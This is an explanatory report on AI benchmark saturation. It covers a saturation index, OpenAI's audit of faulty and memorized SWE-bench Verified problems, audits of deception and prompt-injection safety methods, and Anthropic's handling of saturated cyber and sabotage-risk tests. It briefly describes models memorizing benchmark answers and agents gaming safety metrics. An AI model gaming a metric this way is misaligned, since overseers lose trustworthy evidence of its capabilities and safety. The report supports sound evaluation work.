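Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index from this kind of comparison and applied it to 60 language-model benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the differences between the top five models' scores could be noise, and close to 0 when the scores are clearly different. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, although the upward trend with age wasn't statistically significant.

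The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for test size. Their saturation index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 84%. An ordinary significance test would find a significant difference between these two models. But the index treats the benchmark as having 20 questions and comes out at 0.73, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions it would be 0.002, in the lowest category. When the team recalculated the index with full test sizes, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating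 how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models perform equally well but are still far from the ceiling. But they have no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they use the best score so far instead. A hard test that every current model fails can therefore get the same index as one that every model does nearly perfectly on. Researchers should respond to these cases differently, because a new kind of model may improve scores on the hard test again.

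The study found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping test questions private didn't seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. Larger tests had lower saturation indexes, though the index's formula partly guarantees this. The benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills, so safety tests may saturate at a different rate.

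### Errors that belong to the test

Akhtar and colleagues found that 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions. As models learn to answer more of the sound questions, faulty ones make up a growing share of their failures.

The clearest account of detecting saturation comes from a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports from public software projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and the fix must pass all of them. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had reached a limit.

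OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a separate team rechecked every fault they reported.

| Result of the review | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% |
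| Tests check for functions that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% |

In one faulty problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description. A programmer who fixed the bug with a function of any other name would fail.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If none of them can be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score is 83.6%, less than three points above the best score of 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information memorized from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.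 A score above 83.6% would therefore have been a sign of memorization.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken, which shows that replacement tests need auditing as well.

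Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month as OpenAI's audit, had already shown a sign of trouble. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.9% for its predecessor. Between the same two models, scores rose from 59.8% to 65.4% on a test of command-line work and from 37.6% to 68.8% on a set of abstract puzzles. When one score stays flat while related ones rise, researchers have a good reason to examine the tasks the model still fails on the flat test.

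OpenAI looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it could find tests that reject good answers but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. This is a reasonable way to look for a hidden ceiling on a coding benchmark, but on a safety benchmark the most important faults may be among the passes, where the grader has marked a harmful or evasive reply as safe. Auditors should therefore read a sample of passes too. They should also have people attempt the items, as Bartoldson's team did when it found that some attacked images were no longer recognizable.

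### A score that rises without better behavior

To find out whether a score still tracks the target, researchers have to compare it with a measure nobody has optimized. Chen and colleagues did this by auditing methods from different parts of the deception and prompt-injection leaderboards, with 100 audits per method.

On deception, the winner was rated 5.7, slightly worse than the 5.4 for the method near the middle. On prompt injection, the method near the middle improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. In both cases, the audits detected little or no improvement from the middle of the leaderboard to the top.

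The deception result is too imprecise to show whether the winner was better or worse than the method near the middle. The margins of error were 0.61 points for the winner and 0.64 for the other method, so the margin on the difference was about 0.9. The winner could be anywhere from 1.1 points worse to 0.65 points better. A gain of 0.65 would be worth having, since it is nearly a third of what the method near the middle gained over the untrained model. Cutting the margin on the difference to half a point would take about 310 audits of each method.

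Chen and colleagues present the pattern as an open question, because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. They offer three explanations:

- The benchmarks may have reached their limit. Once a method satisfies them, a higher score may not correspond to anything that the audits measure.
- The models may have reached theirs. All of them were small and each method had only about 30 minutes of training, so the winners may be about as safe as such models can get.
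- The gains may be steady but logarithmic, with each doubling of the score buying the same improvement in the audit. Going from 5% of the headroom to 40% takes three doublings, while going from 40% to 80% takes only one, so the last stretch would look flat on an ordinary chart.

If the benchmarks are the limit, the team should add new ones. If the models are the limit, it should use larger models or train for longer. If the gains are logarithmic, further hill-climbing still helps, but each gain takes more effort than the last.

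The team's experiment with surprising methods is some evidence that the benchmarks, rather than the small model, are limiting measured progress, at least for power seeking. The best surprising method only tied with the best ordinary method on the benchmarks but was far safer in the audits, so the small model could evidently improve in a way the benchmarks didn't detect. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true for deception or prompt injection. To find out, the team could audit 30 or more methods from the upper half of the leaderboard, then apply the same methods to a larger model with more training time.

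### What developers do with saturated tests

Developers report saturation most explicitly on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. They use these tests to rule out danger rather than raising the scores to make a model safer. A model that fails an easy hacking test is unlikely to carry out a serious attack. Once a model passes, the test can no longer rule out danger, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

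In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's current cyber evaluations. The model solved nearly every Cybench task within 30 attempts. On CyberGym, it solved 66% of tasks on the first attempt, well below the maximum. Anthropic was concerned that its internal tests had shown abilities that neither benchmark captured, so it could no longer use the benchmarks to track progress.

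Anthropic replaced these tests with harder ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 introduced cyber benchmarks that no earlier Anthropic system card had used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists four tests of cyber capability, none of which is Cybench or CyberGym. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in the card, so the new tests again measured differences between strong models.

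Anthropic could easily rule out the next level of risk from automated AI research only if a model scored below certain thresholds, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic relied instead on its general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher. People can consider long projects that no benchmark covers, but outsiders can't check their impressions as easily as a score, and these people worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic also promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage, so that its decision wouldn't rest on such judgments alone.

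In another case, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards took a test where AI agents run influence campaigns, and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. The simulated people are a good reason for doubt. Saturation is a weaker one, because reaching the threshold is still some evidence of danger, even if the test is too easy to show how far beyond it the model is.

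Anthropic's alignment audit still distinguishes between its models, with Mythos 5.1 doing slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. But in the card that reports these results, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of incidents that developers had disclosed over the summer. A metric can therefore rank models clearly even when the most important evidence about what it is meant to measure comes from elsewhere.

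### When to stop climbing

A metric hasn't necessarily saturated when its leaderboard stops rising. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' agents found their winner 80 hours before the run ended, and their next 112 submissions produced nothing better. The winner scored 38.7%, but versions that the team rejected for side effects scored up to 54.4%. Higher scores were possible, but the agents had run out of acceptable ways to reach them. A team in this position may want to stop to save money, but it shouldn't conclude that the model is as safe as the test can show.

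Akhtar and colleagues recommend that, before anyone uses a benchmark, its designers decide when they will revise or retire it. A team can make the same decision about its metric before it starts hill-climbing. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, which a team should adjust to its budget and to how much harm a mistake could do.

| What to track | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
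| The new leader's advantage over the old one, on fresh questions | Whenever the lead changes | The advantage is within the noise three times in a row |
| The number of questions the leader still fails | Whenever the lead changes | It fails five or fewer |
| The leader's failures and a sample of its passes, read by people | When the score reaches 90% or stops rising | Half the failures are faults in the test, or any common type of pass is wrong |
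| Audits of the leader and of the leader at the last check | Every 25 to 30 methods | The audits rule out an improvement large enough to matter |
| Incidents and complaints from real use | Continuously | The model does something serious that the test should have caught |

Under the rule for audits, the team must rule out a useful improvement, which is harder than failing to find one. With 100 audits of each method, a team would often see no clear difference even if the new leader were half a point safer. The team should decide in advance the smallest improvement it cares about, then run enough audits to detect it. It should also save a different audit for the end, because stopping a climb when the audit results look best is a mild form of optimizing for the audit.

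Stopping early saves little money in runs like those of August 2026. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost less than $1,000 for 48 hours, not counting the processors they use. The better reason to stop is that researchers can no longer tell from the score whether the agents have made the model safer, and every further trial gives the agents another chance to find a way to game the metric.

The team's next step depends on which check failed. If noise is the problem, the team can add questions, preferably ones that current models often fail. If people find faulty items, the team should repair or remove them and rescore every method, since the ranking may change. If the audits have stopped improving, the team needs a benchmark with a different format or source, because more questions of the same kind won't help. After a serious incident, the team should first check whether the existing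 test can reproduce the failure.

Before switching to a new test, the team should run both tests on the same few models so that it can compare new results with old ones. It can also keep running the old test to catch regressions. If a model fails questions that all its predecessors passed, the team should investigate, even if passing those questions no longer counts as progress.
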